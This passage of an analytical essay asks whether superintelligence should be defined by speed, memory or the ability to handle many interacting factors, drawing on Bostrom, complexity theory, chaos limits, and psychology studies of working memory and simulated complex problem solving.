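
Brute force also requires a test for success. In chess, the clerk can play the games and count the wins, but an ill-defined problem has no agreed test for solutions. A faster clerk would only produce more plans that nobody could rank. Of the three readings of the proposal, the one about ill-defined problems therefore has the best claim to identify an ability that speed can't provide.

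### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do after building whatever it needs. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach because each is best at a different kind of task. But he argues that any of them could in time develop the technology to create the other two, so their indirect reach is the same. For example, a speed superintelligence faced with a problem that needs better thinking would do centuries of research on minds, build a better thinker and give it the problem.

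This would remove the contrast between speed and quality if "superintelligent" meant "able to become, or to build, something that can solve these problems". But people may then be superintelligent already, because if human engineers can eventually build a superintelligence, everything it can do is within humanity's indirect reach today. A definition that applies to us before we have built anything doesn't distinguish superintelligence from human intelligence. Direct reach, or what a system can already do, is the better candidate for a criterion, just as we don't call someone a surgeon because they could train as one.

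Indirect reach counts against the stronger claim that speed is irrelevant. If a fast human-like mind would eventually gain the quality it lacked, then speed is one way to get that quality.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, finds Bostrom's claim odd for a different reason. He does not see why very fast thinking would lead to better thinking, since the two are supposed to be independent. He argues that processors have become enormously faster, but that this alone did not improve the quality of AI. He attributes the improvement to better theories and algorithms and to increased capacity, which let researchers run computations they had previously only imagined, as with deep learning in computer vision.

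The last part of this seems to weaken the argument considerably, because researchers who could describe a computation but lacked the computing power to run it already had the method. The difference between a faster processor and many processors running side by side matters to an engineer, but both let a system complete more steps in a given time, which is what speed means here. Wilks's claim that the steps had to belong to the right algorithm is stronger.

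He also points out that a fast mind may have to wait for a slow body. Someone with a superfast mind could compute statistics about the names in a phone book, but could turn its pages only at the usual speed. A speed superintelligence trying to build a better mind would likewise have to wait whenever it needed an experiment. If the research takes a hundred years of thought and ten years of waiting, a millionfold speed-up cuts the thinking to under an hour, but the waiting still takes ten years. How quickly indirect reach becomes direct reach depends on the proportion of thinking to waiting, which nobody knows for research on minds.

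### What a millionfold speed-up buys

Take the epidemic planner again, now with n on-or-off measures. If any measure might interact with any group of the others, the only sure way to find the best plan is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. Suppose that trying a plan takes one step and that the planner's computer can complete B steps before the decision is due. The largest manageable n satisfies

2ⁿ = B, or n = log₂ B.

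If the computer becomes a million times faster, the limit rises from log₂ B to log₂(1,000,000 × B), which equals log₂ B + log₂ 1,000,000. The second term is about 20, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so the planner can handle about 20 more measures, whatever the value of B.

Suppose instead that someone finds a method that needs only n² steps. The limit is then n = √B, so a millionfold increase in B multiplies it by 1,000.

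| Steps available | Measures manageable by trying every plan | Measures manageable by the n² method |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 19 | 1,000 |
| 10¹² | 39 | 1,000,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 59 | 1,000,000,000 |

With the better method, a computer can handle 1,000 measures in a million steps, while a computer a trillion times faster that tries every plan can handle only 59. According to *Superintelligence 5*, the components of a digital mind could be ten million times faster than neurons. That speed would let a mind that could only try every plan handle about 23 more measures.

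The same arithmetic applies to memory. Wilks notes that computing has a trade-off between speed and storage, since a program can look up an answer instead of working it out. A planner could prepare a table with the right response to every combination of yes-or-no factors. At one byte per combination, a table for 40 factors takes about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A table for 60 factors would take a million such disks, so a millionfold increase in memory also adds about 20 factors.

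Suppose a planner must decide which of 30 towns along a road should close their schools, and each closure affects infections only in that town and the next one along. There are over a billion possible plans, but a better method than checking each one lets the planner skip nearly all of them. The planner works down the road and keeps only two plans at each town, the best so far that closes its schools and the best that leaves them open. Each can continue in two ways at the next town, which makes four candidates, and the planner again keeps the best of each kind. Discarding the others loses nothing because earlier towns have no effect further down the road. The method takes about 120 steps for all 30 towns.

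If a planner notices that 20 measures fall into four groups of five that don't affect one another, it can find the best setting for each group separately, in 4 × 2⁵ = 128 steps instead of about a million. A program that only tried plans would not notice this, however fast it ran. This is the strongest theoretical support for the proposal that the criterion of superintelligence is solving multi-factor problems, rather than speed or memory. It also fits what Simon found about problems that nearly split into parts.

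But with the better method, the step in the table from 1,000 measures to a million came entirely from speed. Speed is worth far more to a planner who has a good method than to one who doesn't, so the two complement each other more than they compete, as Vinge's example of the rewired and accelerated dog suggested. A criterion based on the number of factors a mind can handle will therefore reward speed as well.

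A good method also isn't always faster. If each step of the n² method took a million times as long as trying one plan, trying every plan would be quicker for up to 29 measures. And for some problems, nobody has found a method like this. Even if measures interact only in pairs, finding the best plan can be very hard when the pairs form a tangled network instead of a line.

### Whether complexity caps what an AI can do

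Computer scientists call a large family of problems "NP-hard". No known method solves every case of these problems exactly without the number of steps growing explosively as the problem gets larger, and most experts believe none exists. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion different trips. Deutsch made an exception for this problem when he said that brains can run any program, since many such problems would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

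Some writers conclude that no AI can be very far ahead of people. Gwern's essay reconstructs the argument, mainly from posts by the technologist Ramez Naam. In this argument, most tasks that matter are in these hard classes, and hard tasks can be solved only when they are small. The best solver would therefore handle only slightly larger tasks than everyone else, for slightly larger rewards that make little difference in the long run. If this were right, superintelligence of any form would be a disappointment, and there would be little point in arguing over its criterion.

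Gwern thinks that every one of these premises is questionable or false. The hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, and people rarely need either. Programmers have found the shortest tours for as many as 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. A solver can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly does fine once someone paints lines on the floor.

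The premise about small rewards is no stronger, because small advantages on single decisions add up over a long series of them. Gwern compares the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo with the world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Based on their ratings, Komodo should score about 94 per cent in a single game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. Chess and Go are also computationally hard in the sense that was supposed to protect human work, yet machines overtook people at both.

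Gwern convincingly rebuts the claim that powerful AI is mathematically impossible, but doesn't show that any particular AI will be powerful. Gwern concludes only that complexity classes provide little evidence either way.

The implications for speed are mixed. Approximating, specialising and redefining a problem are improvements in method, but Gwern's list of escapes also includes better hardware, faster implementations and using more resources. Developers of current AI systems use more resources when they allow more computing time per question. Complexity theory ignores such constant factors by design. A machine that runs the same algorithm as a person, only a million times faster, is in the same complexity class but would always finish first.

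The examples are also all well-defined problems. Programmers know that the world tour is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible because they can calculate a length that no tour could beat. Nobody can calculate a similar bound for the best response to an epidemic, so nobody can say whether a plan is nearly as good as possible or only better than the previous one.

### The limit that chaos sets

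Some problems remain hard even with more speed and better methods. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, as in the earlier example where two almost equal starting numbers soon gave unrelated results. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask what this means for a mind whose computing power and memory are limited only by the laws of physics.

Let a forecaster's initial error be e, let it double every d days, and let the forecast become useless when the error reaches E. After t days the error is e × 2^(t/d), so the forecast lasts for

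t = d × log₂(E/e).

If the error doubles every two days and the forecaster can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one, the forecast is good for about 20 days. Measuring twice as accurately adds two days, and measuring a million times as accurately adds 40. The gain is logarithmic, as it was when a millionfold speed-up yielded 20 measures, but here a cleverer method can't overcome the limit, because the measurements don't contain the information about the distant future. Quantum uncertainty also sets a minimum measurement error.

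Weather is the standard example of a chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson report that detailed simulations are fairly good for a few days but useless after about ten, when guessing from the historical climate of the place does better. Climate records still help because the statistics of a chaotic system can be predictable even when its particular course isn't. A superintelligence could therefore do somewhat better than people by finding patterns they have missed. Other chaotic systems are harder to predict because their statistics shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

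Heninger and Johnson describe two reasons a superintelligence may not be much better than people at a task. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can be good at it. So neither a draw at noughts and crosses nor a failure to forecast the weather on a particular afternoon three months away is evidence against a superintelligence.

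A fair test has to score solvers against what the available information allows. Failure counts against a solver if another solver with the same measurements does better, if the solver was overconfident, or if it kept trying to predict something it could have controlled. Gwern's essay quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, "All processes that are unstable we shall control." For example, planners who can't foresee which traveller will start the next outbreak can still arrange for quick testing wherever it starts.

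In practice, it is hard to tell whether a solver has reached such a limit. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that unpredictability is harder to prove for messy systems than for textbook ones. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically in some conditions, and Heninger and Johnson think it likely that this makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. They leave open how far the chaos extends to the brain as a whole. An epidemic depends on the behaviour of millions of people, so a single failed forecast isn't enough to tell whether the planner reached a real limit or missed something.

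## Experiments on how many factors people can handle at once

Chaos limits every forecaster, but people working in their heads reach a limit much sooner, when only four or five factors interact. The main evidence comes from an experiment in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), by the psychologists Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain. They asked 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science to interpret bar charts. The participants had experience with this kind of data, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the results.

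Each problem had a bar chart of invented data on an everyday topic, such as which cakes people prefer, and an incomplete description in words. The participants had to complete the description so that it matched the chart. Here is a problem of the same kind with four factors, using made-up ratings out of ten instead of bars:

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, iced, chocolate | 6 | 5 |
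| Rich, iced, carrot | 9 | 4 |
| Rich, plain, chocolate | 5 | 3 |
| Rich, plain, carrot | 7 | 4 |
| Low-fat, iced, chocolate | 6 | 4 |
| Low-fat, iced, carrot | 8 | 4 |
| Low-fat, plain, chocolate | 4 | 3 |
| Low-fat, plain, carrot | 5 | 3 |

People prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. This preference is stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. The gap between carrot and chocolate is wider when the cakes are iced than when they are plain. Does icing widen this gap more for rich cakes or for low-fat ones?

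Most people will find this unpleasant to do in their heads. With a pencil it is easy:

1. Subtract frozen from fresh in every row. This gives 1, 5, 2 and 3 for the rich cakes and 2, 4, 1 and 2 for the low-fat ones.
2. Subtract chocolate from carrot. For the rich cakes the gap is 4 with icing and 1 without. For the low-fat cakes it is 2 with icing and 1 without.
3. Subtract plain from iced. Icing widens the gap by 3 for rich cakes and by 1 for low-fat cakes, so the answer is rich.

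This takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 subtractions, including the final comparison of 3 with 1. With n factors that each take two values, there are 2ⁿ ratings and 2ⁿ − 1 subtractions, so adding a fifth factor would require 31 subtractions in total.

Halford's participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than chance. Their confidence also fell, and according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the experiment, they made comments such as "I kept losing information". The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most a person can process at once.

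The problems had to be artificial because people normally break up a large problem without noticing. A baker treats creaming the butter, sugar and egg as one step. An interaction is harder to break up, because you can't work out how much icing changes the preference for fresh carrot cake by considering icing alone. To make sure that four factors weren't harder just because there was more to read, the researchers compared one three-factor problem with a pair of two-factor problems that had the same total number of bars and about the same number of words. They compared four factors with three in the same way.

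Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, later gave 86 Chinese college students a version of the cake task. Each student answered two problems of each type, which makes 172 answers per type:

| Problem | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A pair of two-factor interactions | 158 (92%) | 24 seconds |
| One three-factor interaction | 144 (84%) | 36 seconds |
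| A pair of three-factor interactions | 144 (84%) | 52 seconds |
| One four-factor interaction | 123 (72%) | 65 seconds |

This confirms that an extra interacting factor makes the task harder even when the amount of information stays the same. But with four factors, the students still scored far above the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing among four options. They had rated their prior knowledge of interactions as low, though they did get worked examples and practice. Four factors seem to be difficult but manageable. Du and Sun did not test five, so the evidence that performance falls to chance at that point still comes from Halford's 30 participants and one kind of puzzle.

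### Relational complexity

Halford's experiment tested a theory he had developed earlier with two computer scientists. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) proposed that the load a task puts on the mind depends much more on how many interacting variables someone must represent at once than on how many steps the task takes. Counting the peas in a box, for example, takes many steps, but none of them is demanding.

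Halford and colleagues illustrate relational complexity with the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money we have, the relation is binary, and we could write it as a list of pairs, each an amount of money and a restaurant. Suppose we also spend more on important occasions, but mainly when we have plenty of money. Money and importance now interact, so the list needs triples. If hunger also makes us extravagant, except when we are really poor, it needs quadruples. Each added variable gives the relation another "argument", or slot to fill, and the number of arguments is its relational complexity. In the neural-network models they examined, relations with more arguments also required more computation.

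One example of a sentence that overloads people is "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It has only nine words, all of them easy, but a listener has to work out who did what to whom all at once. It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.

From a range of such studies, they put the human limit at about one relation with four arguments, and called it a soft limit. In the restaurant example, this is three interacting factors plus the choice that depends on them. The later experiment put the limit at four factors. The difference may come from the wording of the cake problems, which encouraged people to treat the preference for fresh over frozen as a single thing that the other factors modified. So whether people can handle three or four interacting factors depends partly on how one counts, which makes the number hard to use as a threshold.

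The complexity of a task also depends on how someone does it. Halford and colleagues define it by the least demanding strategy available to humans. They discuss a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller, who asked what day tomorrow is if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday. The puzzle is surprisingly frustrating, but a little notation breaks it into easy steps. If we call today t, the day before yesterday is t − 2 and five days after that is t + 3. Since t + 3 is Friday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday.

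In another of Du and Sun's experiments, students put letters in order from clues such as B < G, G > K and B < K. They averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four, so the fourth letter made hardly any difference. They could probably place the letters one or two at a time, which is much harder to do with cakes.

Relational complexity is therefore a better measure of difficulty than a count of factors or possible interactions, since it excludes those a solver can handle separately. But it measures difficulty for people. Halford and colleagues point out that the best strategy for a person may not resemble any algorithm used in artificial intelligence. A machine with a different strategy would face a different complexity on the same task, so relational complexity can't be the scale Chen wanted for comparing people with machines.

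### Working memory and reasoning

The limit on interacting factors looks a lot like the limit on working memory, the small amount of information a mind can hold and manipulate at once. In *The Magical Mystery Four*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan puts the central store of young adults at three to five meaningful items. People often repeat back longer lists by using tricks such as saying the words over to themselves. When one experiment blocked this trick by making people say "the" throughout, they remembered only about three units.

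Remembering four words may be a different ability from relating four variables. Halford and colleagues separate storage from processing. When someone adds 79 and 86 in their head, adding 9 and 6 is processing, and remembering the 5 and the carried 1 while working on the tens is storage.

There is some evidence that the two limits have a common source. *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) tested people on word lists of different lengths. With longer lists they made more mistakes, mostly by confusing one word on the list with another, and very rarely chose a word that had not been on it. They remembered the words but lost track of which went where. Oberauer concluded that the limit applies to "bindings", the temporary links between an item and its place or role. Relating four variables also requires such links, so this explanation of memory for lists is close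 to Halford's theory. Cowan replied that Oberauer's second experiment also contained evidence for a limit on the number of words, and that the nature of the capacity limit was unresolved.

Researchers have also asked whether people with more working memory reason better. They usually measure reasoning as "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve new problems. The standard test is Raven's matrices, in which people see a grid of shapes with one missing, work out the rule, and choose the shape that completes the grid.

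Ackerman, Beier and Boyle (2005), in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and found an average correlation of 0.479 between working memory and general intelligence, after correcting for measurement error. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no straight-line relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes along with variation in the other, which here is about 23 per cent.

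Two groups quickly objected that the estimate was too low. Kane, Hambrick and Conway reanalysed 14 data sets with more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning, which means the two share about half of their variation. Another group, which included Oberauer, reanalysed the original data and found a correlation of 0.85, which raises the shared variation to about 72 per cent.

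Much of the disagreement is about statistics. Ackerman and colleagues averaged correlations between pairs of tests. But someone's score on a memory test with digits also reflects how comfortable they are with digits, which has little to do with a puzzle about shapes. Kane and colleagues looked at studies that gave people several tests of each ability and estimated what those tests had in common. This should get closer to the abilities themselves, which matter most for the proposal, so the higher figures are probably more relevant. Even a correlation of 0.85 leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained. *The Impact of Symmetry* notes that the correlations are seldom perfect even after correction for measurement error, which is one reason some researchers reject the view that working memory and reasoning are the same thing.

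The link with speed is weaker. People who respond faster in simple timed tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, also tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but the correlation is usually modest. According to *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability*, the correlation rises when the tasks get more complex, presumably because they demand more of working memory.

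*Process differences as a function of test modifications* (Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman, 2022) describes a long disagreement over how much weight intelligence tests should give to speed and how much to "level", meaning roughly how hard a problem someone can solve if time isn't short. A strict time limit mixes the two, because a slow person may fail the last ten puzzles without having read them. Judging superintelligence by the difficulty of the problems it can solve, rather than by its speed, in effect means judging it by level.

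### What the correlations leave open

We would expect working memory and reasoning to correlate if limited memory held reasoning back. We would also expect this if good reasoners did better on memory tests because they found clever ways to organise the material, or if both depended on something else, such as the ability to pay attention for half an hour.

Correlations also depend on differences between people, so they can miss a limit that everyone shares, such as the one at four or five factors. If everyone had a working memory of exactly four items, working memory wouldn't correlate with reasoning, but the limit could still stop everyone from handling a fifth factor. So even the lowest estimate, 0.479, wouldn't show that memory matters little to multi-factor reasoning.

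Researchers have tried to test more directly whether limited working memory causes people to fail puzzles. One idea was to see whether working memory predicts success better on puzzles that require people to keep more in mind. But according to one paper's title, *intelligence test items varying in capacity demands cannot be used to test* the causal claim. Part of the difficulty is that when almost everybody fails a puzzle, success on it can't correlate strongly with anything, even if lack of memory is the reason they fail.

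The same paper describes an earlier analysis of Raven's matrices, which found that high scorers differed from low scorers in two ways. They could manage more goals and rules at once, which is plainly a matter of working memory. They were also better at finding abstract relations among the shapes, which need not depend on working memory. This second difference gives some support to the view that solving hard problems involves an ability beyond memory.

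A more direct method is to occupy people's working memory and measure how their reasoning changes. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports experiments in which people solved matrix puzzles while doing a second task. Their scores fell when the second task occupied the part of working memory that controls attention, so working memory seems to affect reasoning. But the effect was too small for working memory to account for all of fluid intelligence.

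If memory causes reasoning, we might expect training memory to improve reasoning. A 2019 meta-analysis by Sala and colleagues, listed in the *‘DNB’ directory* on Gwern's website, found no such benefit for older adults' cognitive skills. This is evidence against one simple version of the causal claim, but it isn't very strong, because people can get better at a memory exercise by learning tricks that suit it, without enlarging the working memory that is supposed to improve reasoning.

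Halford's experiment is better evidence for a ceiling than any of the correlations, because it raised the number of factors while holding the amount of information roughly constant. The participants' complaints also fit a memory limit. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford said the cake problems required people to build relations between relations in working memory. He added that a worker with too many variables to consider may slip into a simplified version of the task that doesn't allow for everything, and so decide wrongly. His example was the coordination of fire-fighting, and an epidemic planner could make the same mistake.

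Speed could also matter here through its effect on memory. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* (Uittenhove and Vergauwe, 2019) describes a hypothesis, more than 40 years old, that people keep items in mind by refreshing each one in turn before it fades. If an item fades after two seconds and takes half a second to refresh, a person can keep four items in mind. Someone who refreshed them twice as fast could keep eight. If the hypothesis is right, the size of working memory depends partly on speed, so the two can't be fully separated. The hypothesis still lacked a conclusive test when Uittenhove and Vergauwe took it up.

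### How people get past the limit

One way people solve problems with more than four factors is to group several things into a unit, which psychologists call a chunk. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) distinguishes the number of chunks a person can hold from the amount of information in each, and describes "recoding" as a way to fit more into a chunk. The twelve binary digits 110101001110 are hard to remember, but someone who knows that 110 stands for 6, 101 for 5 and 001 for 1 can remember 6516 instead and convert it back later. Similarly, the letters FBICIAIRS are easy to remember for an American who recognises the initials of three government agencies.

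Experts do the same with factors. Epidemiologists use R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. In a simple model,

R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious × share of people still susceptible.

With 10 contacts a day, a 5 per cent chance of infection, 5 infectious days and 80 per cent of people susceptible, R is 10 × 0.05 × 5 × 0.8, or 2. An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. A planner who thinks in terms of R holds one number in mind instead of four, which leaves room to think about hospital beds and public patience.

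Halford and colleagues add that grouping makes some of the relations inside the chunk inaccessible. Another disease, with 4 contacts a day, a 25 per cent chance of infection, 2.5 infectious days and the same 80 per cent susceptible, would also have an R of 2. If the planner can isolate everyone after two days, R falls to 0.8 in the first epidemic and the outbreak dies away, but in the second it only falls to 1.6 and the outbreak continues. A planner who knew only that R was 2 couldn't have told the two epidemics apart, so expertise includes knowing when to go back to the separate factors.

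Chunks also depend on long-term memory, which holds the list of agencies, the code for binary digits and the formula for R. Long-term memory can help to some extent even with meaningless material. When psychologists pointed out that arrays of coloured squares were being repeated, people's performance improved after a single repetition, although it often hadn't improved after dozens of repetitions that nobody pointed out. So people can use long-term memory to get around the limits of working memory, but only if they recognise that they have seen the material before.

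People can also get past the limit by putting part of the problem on paper. *Flexibility in data interpretation* argues that a graph can turn a relation between several numbers into one visual feature. For example, the difference between two bars is the distance between their tops, which a reader may take in without considering each value separately. A table doesn't do this, so the cake problem above is probably a little harder than it would be as a chart. Practice also helps. Peebles and Ali (2015), in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, found that the choice between bars and lines did not affect experts reading two-factor interactions the way it affects novices.

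Some people think that such aids help only partly. The forum note *Draft/WIP* suggests that inventing a new concept requires holding all its parts in mind at once, so some ideas are beyond even the smartest people in a field, although a whiteboard helps somewhat. The note presents this as a guess, and it would be hard to test because nobody can list the ideas that people have failed to have. Halford similarly remarked that we couldn't understand the world if it had five dimensions. But mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with five or more dimensions, so by understanding he must mean something like picturing the whole thing at once.

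### A cause need not be a criterion

Working memory limits multi-factor reasoning in people, at least when they have no paper and no familiar way to group the factors. The proposed criterion can therefore exclude at most long-term storage, the kind of memory a database has a lot of. Even that exclusion is questionable, because long-term memory supplies the chunks that let an expert handle problems a beginner can't.

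The cake problem also stops being hard when people have plenty of time, stored information and somewhere to write. Anyone who can subtract can solve the five-factor version on paper in a few minutes, once someone has shown them the method. The academics failed mostly because they lacked mental workspace, which is easy to add to a machine. Given the ratings, a laptop can work out a twenty-factor interaction, which takes 1,048,575 subtractions, in well under a second. That is about sixteen factors more than the best human performance in Halford's experiment, yet nobody would call the laptop superintelligent. If the proposal only requires a mind to handle more interacting factors at once than people can, ordinary statistical software already meets it.

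A defender can reply that a cause of an ability need not be the criterion for it. Large lungs help a runner win a marathon, but the winner is whoever finishes first, and a runner with ordinary lungs and an excellent stride can win. Similarly, working memory might help people solve multi-factor problems, but the test would still be whether they solve them, and a machine might do so by quite different means.

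This reply is correct as a defense of judging a mind only by its results. But it doesn't support the claim that memory and speed are irrelevant, just as judging a marathon by finishing times doesn't make lungs irrelevant to running. Judging only by results would also mean giving full credit to a system that succeeded through sheer speed or an enormous memory, which the proposal was meant to rule out.

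At a correlation of 0.72, about half of the variation in reasoning is unrelated to working memory, so it should be easy to find two people with the same memory score, one of whom reasons much better. Comparing such pairs on harder and messier problems than the cake problems, with paper allowed, would be a fairer test of whether solving them depends on an ability beyond memory.

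## Studies of people steering simulated complex systems

Since the 1970s, psychologists have set people messier problems than the cake puzzles by putting them in charge of simulated towns, factories and power stations. The computer tracks a set of linked variables. The participant can see some of them, can change a few directly, and has to experiment to find out how they are linked. In a simulated factory, higher wages might improve motivation, which raises output a month later. After each round of decisions, the computer calculates the new state and the participant decides again.

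In a simulation, every participant can start from the same position, which is impossible in a real epidemic. Experimenters can also change the story without changing the equations. Funke (1995), in *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving*, gives the example of a simulated disease that researchers can present as either a harmless flu or a dangerous smallpox outbreak.

### The mayor of Lohhausen

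In the best-known early study, published in 1983 by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner and three colleagues, students ran a small simulated town called Lohhausen. The simulation had more than 2,000 variables. Each participant was mayor for ten simulated years, which took ten hours.

Scores on ordinary intelligence tests didn't predict who governed well. According to Dörner and Funke, the better mayors stayed calm when things got difficult and switched easily between analysing details and considering the town as a whole. Dörner proposed that the simulation measured a separate ability, which he called "operative intelligence".

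The study also tested whether training helped. One group of participants learned about general strategy, another learned about tactics, and a third had no training. The trained participants said the sessions were useful, but Funke reports that the three groups controlled the town equally well.

Dörner and Funke describe how people typically fail in simulations of this kind. Under pressure, people reflect less, act faster, take more risks and break more rules. They also form broader theories about the system and test them less. Some wander from topic to topic. For example, someone playing a mayor might start on the housing shortage, drop it for the town's finances, and drop those when the unemployment figures come in. Knowing more facts wouldn't obviously prevent any of this. Thinking faster might prevent some of it, since the mayor would be under less time pressure.

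The missing link with intelligence has a duller explanation than a new ability. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, point out that a single run of a simulation is like an exam with one question. Its "reliability", meaning how well a person's score on one occasion agrees with their score on another, is likely to be low, and this hides correlations:

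observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

Suppose the true correlation between intelligence and skill at governing is 0.5, the intelligence test has a reliability of 0.9, and one run as mayor has a reliability of 0.25. The observed correlation will be about 0.24, which is easy to miss in a small sample.

Running the simulation again doesn't entirely solve this. Funke notes that people learn about the town during their first term, so the second term is a different test. Each decision also changes the town, so after a few rounds no two mayors are likely to face the same problem, and some may have an easier town to run.

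### A short test, worked through

To get more reliable scores, researchers replaced one huge system with a series of tiny ones. The most widely used test of this type is MicroDYN, which the psychologist Samuel Greiff and colleagues developed. Each system has at most three inputs and three outputs, and a typical test has about nine to twelve systems that take less than five minutes each. In an example from *Taking a Closer Look* (2019), the participant coaches a handball team and must work out how three kinds of training affect the players' motivation, throwing power and exhaustion. In the procedure described in *Common Process Demands of Two Complex Dynamic Control Tasks* (2017), people have 180 seconds to explore a system and draw arrows for the links they find, and then they try to bring the outputs to target values.

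A smaller system of the same type, with invented numbers, has two inputs and two outputs. Each week a coach chooses how many sessions of lifting (L) and jogging (J) the team does. The hidden equations are:

- next week's power = this week's power + 3L + J
- next week's stamina = half of this week's stamina + 2L + 5J

The coach sees only the results. A sensible start is to do nothing for two weeks, then change one input at a time.

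| Week | Lifting | Jogging | Power | Stamina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 8 |

1. In the first two weeks power stays at 10 while stamina falls from 32 to 16 to 8. So without training, power is stable and stamina halves.
2. In week 3, stamina would have halved to 4 without training, but it is 6. Power would have stayed at 10, but it is 13. One session of lifting therefore adds 3 to power and 2 to stamina.
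3. In week 4, stamina would have been 3 and power 13. They are 8 and 14, so one session of jogging adds 1 to power and 5 to stamina.

If the coach had tried one session of each in week 3, power would have risen by 4 and stamina would have been 7 higher than without training, but the coach couldn't have told how much of this came from lifting. The coach could have worked that out after a second week with a different mixture, but only by solving simultaneous equations, which is hard to do mentally.

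Suppose the targets are a power of 22 and a stamina of 18. Stamina will fall from 8 to 4 without training, so training has to add 8 to power and 14 to stamina. This requires 3L + J = 8 and 2L + 5J = 14, which two sessions of each satisfy.

Changing one thing at a time works well on these tests. *Investigating the Predictive Performance of Process Data and Result Data* (2025) describes a similar task, about a climate control unit, from the 2012 round of PISA, an international survey of school pupils. Pupils who changed one thing at a time tended to do much better on that task and on the problem-solving test as a whole.

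The test does not, however, contain the kind of interaction that matters for the proposal. One session of lifting adds 3 to power however much jogging the team does. If the two did interfere with each other, so that the power equation ended in − L × J, the table above would look the same, because at least one input was zero in every week. The coach would choose two sessions of each, expect a power of 22, and get 18. MicroDYN therefore tests whether people can discover links between variables, but only links of the simplest kind.

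Like the cake problem, the test is too easy for a machine. The coach's system has eight coefficients, including the zeros, and each week of results gives two equations, so a few lines of code can recover all the coefficients from the table.

The strategy helps much less in a larger simulation such as the Tailorshop, a shirt factory that participants run for twelve simulated months. Süß and Kretzschmar's version has 27 variables, ten of which the participant sets. A manager who did nothing for one month and then changed one input a month would have only one month left to use the results, even if every effect appeared immediately. Many effects are delayed, and the factory could be bankrupt by then. *Complex problem solving—single ability or complex phenomenon?* notes that MicroDYN also leaves out the skill of reducing complexity, such as seeing which links can be ignored, which was much of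 what made a good epidemic planner.

### How closely success follows intelligence

In *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015) combined 47 studies, with 60 separate samples and 13,740 participants. They found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and success in controlling simulated systems. This rules out the early view that the two are unrelated, but is far from showing that they are the same.

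It made no significant difference how the studies measured intelligence. The type of simulation did matter. Kyllonen, Anguiano Carrasco and Kell (2017), in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*, give the breakdown:

| Type of test | Correlation with intelligence | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Several tiny systems, such as MicroDYN | 0.59 | 35% |
| One system built from linear equations | 0.47 | 22% |
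| One large simulation with many variables | 0.34 | 12% |
| All types together | 0.43 | 19% |

The more a test resembles running a real town, the less its scores correlate with intelligence test scores. But the large simulations are also less reliable, which by itself would lower their correlations, so the pattern does not necessarily show that realistic problems require abilities that intelligence tests don't measure.

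If the tiny systems and the large simulations were equally closely related to intelligence, the formula above implies that the large ones would have to be only roughly a third as reliable as the tiny ones for unreliability to explain the whole gap, since (0.34/0.59)² is 0.33. When Süß and Kretzschmar had people run two shirt factories, the two scores correlated at 0.67. Reliability can't exceed 1, so the shirt factory was at least two-thirds as reliable as any short test. That is one simulation, which the researchers had revised to fix problems with its scoring, and others may be much less reliable. Still, it suggests that large simulations require something that the short tests don't, which Süß and Kretzschmar think is mainly knowledge of the subject.

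### A separate ability or reasoning under another name

The main evidence for a separate ability is that scores on these tests predict some differences in school grades and job performance that reasoning tests miss. *A longitudinal study of higher-order thinking skills* (2015) cites research in which three different problem-solving tests together explained some of the variation in school grades that reasoning did not, though Dörner and Funke call the improvement from MicroDYN small. Süß and Kretzschmar describe a study that followed police officers' job performance for 20 months. Intelligence alone accounted for 7.3 per cent of the variation in performance, success in two simulations accounted for a further 3.9 per cent, and what the officers had learned about the simulated systems for 3.0 per cent.

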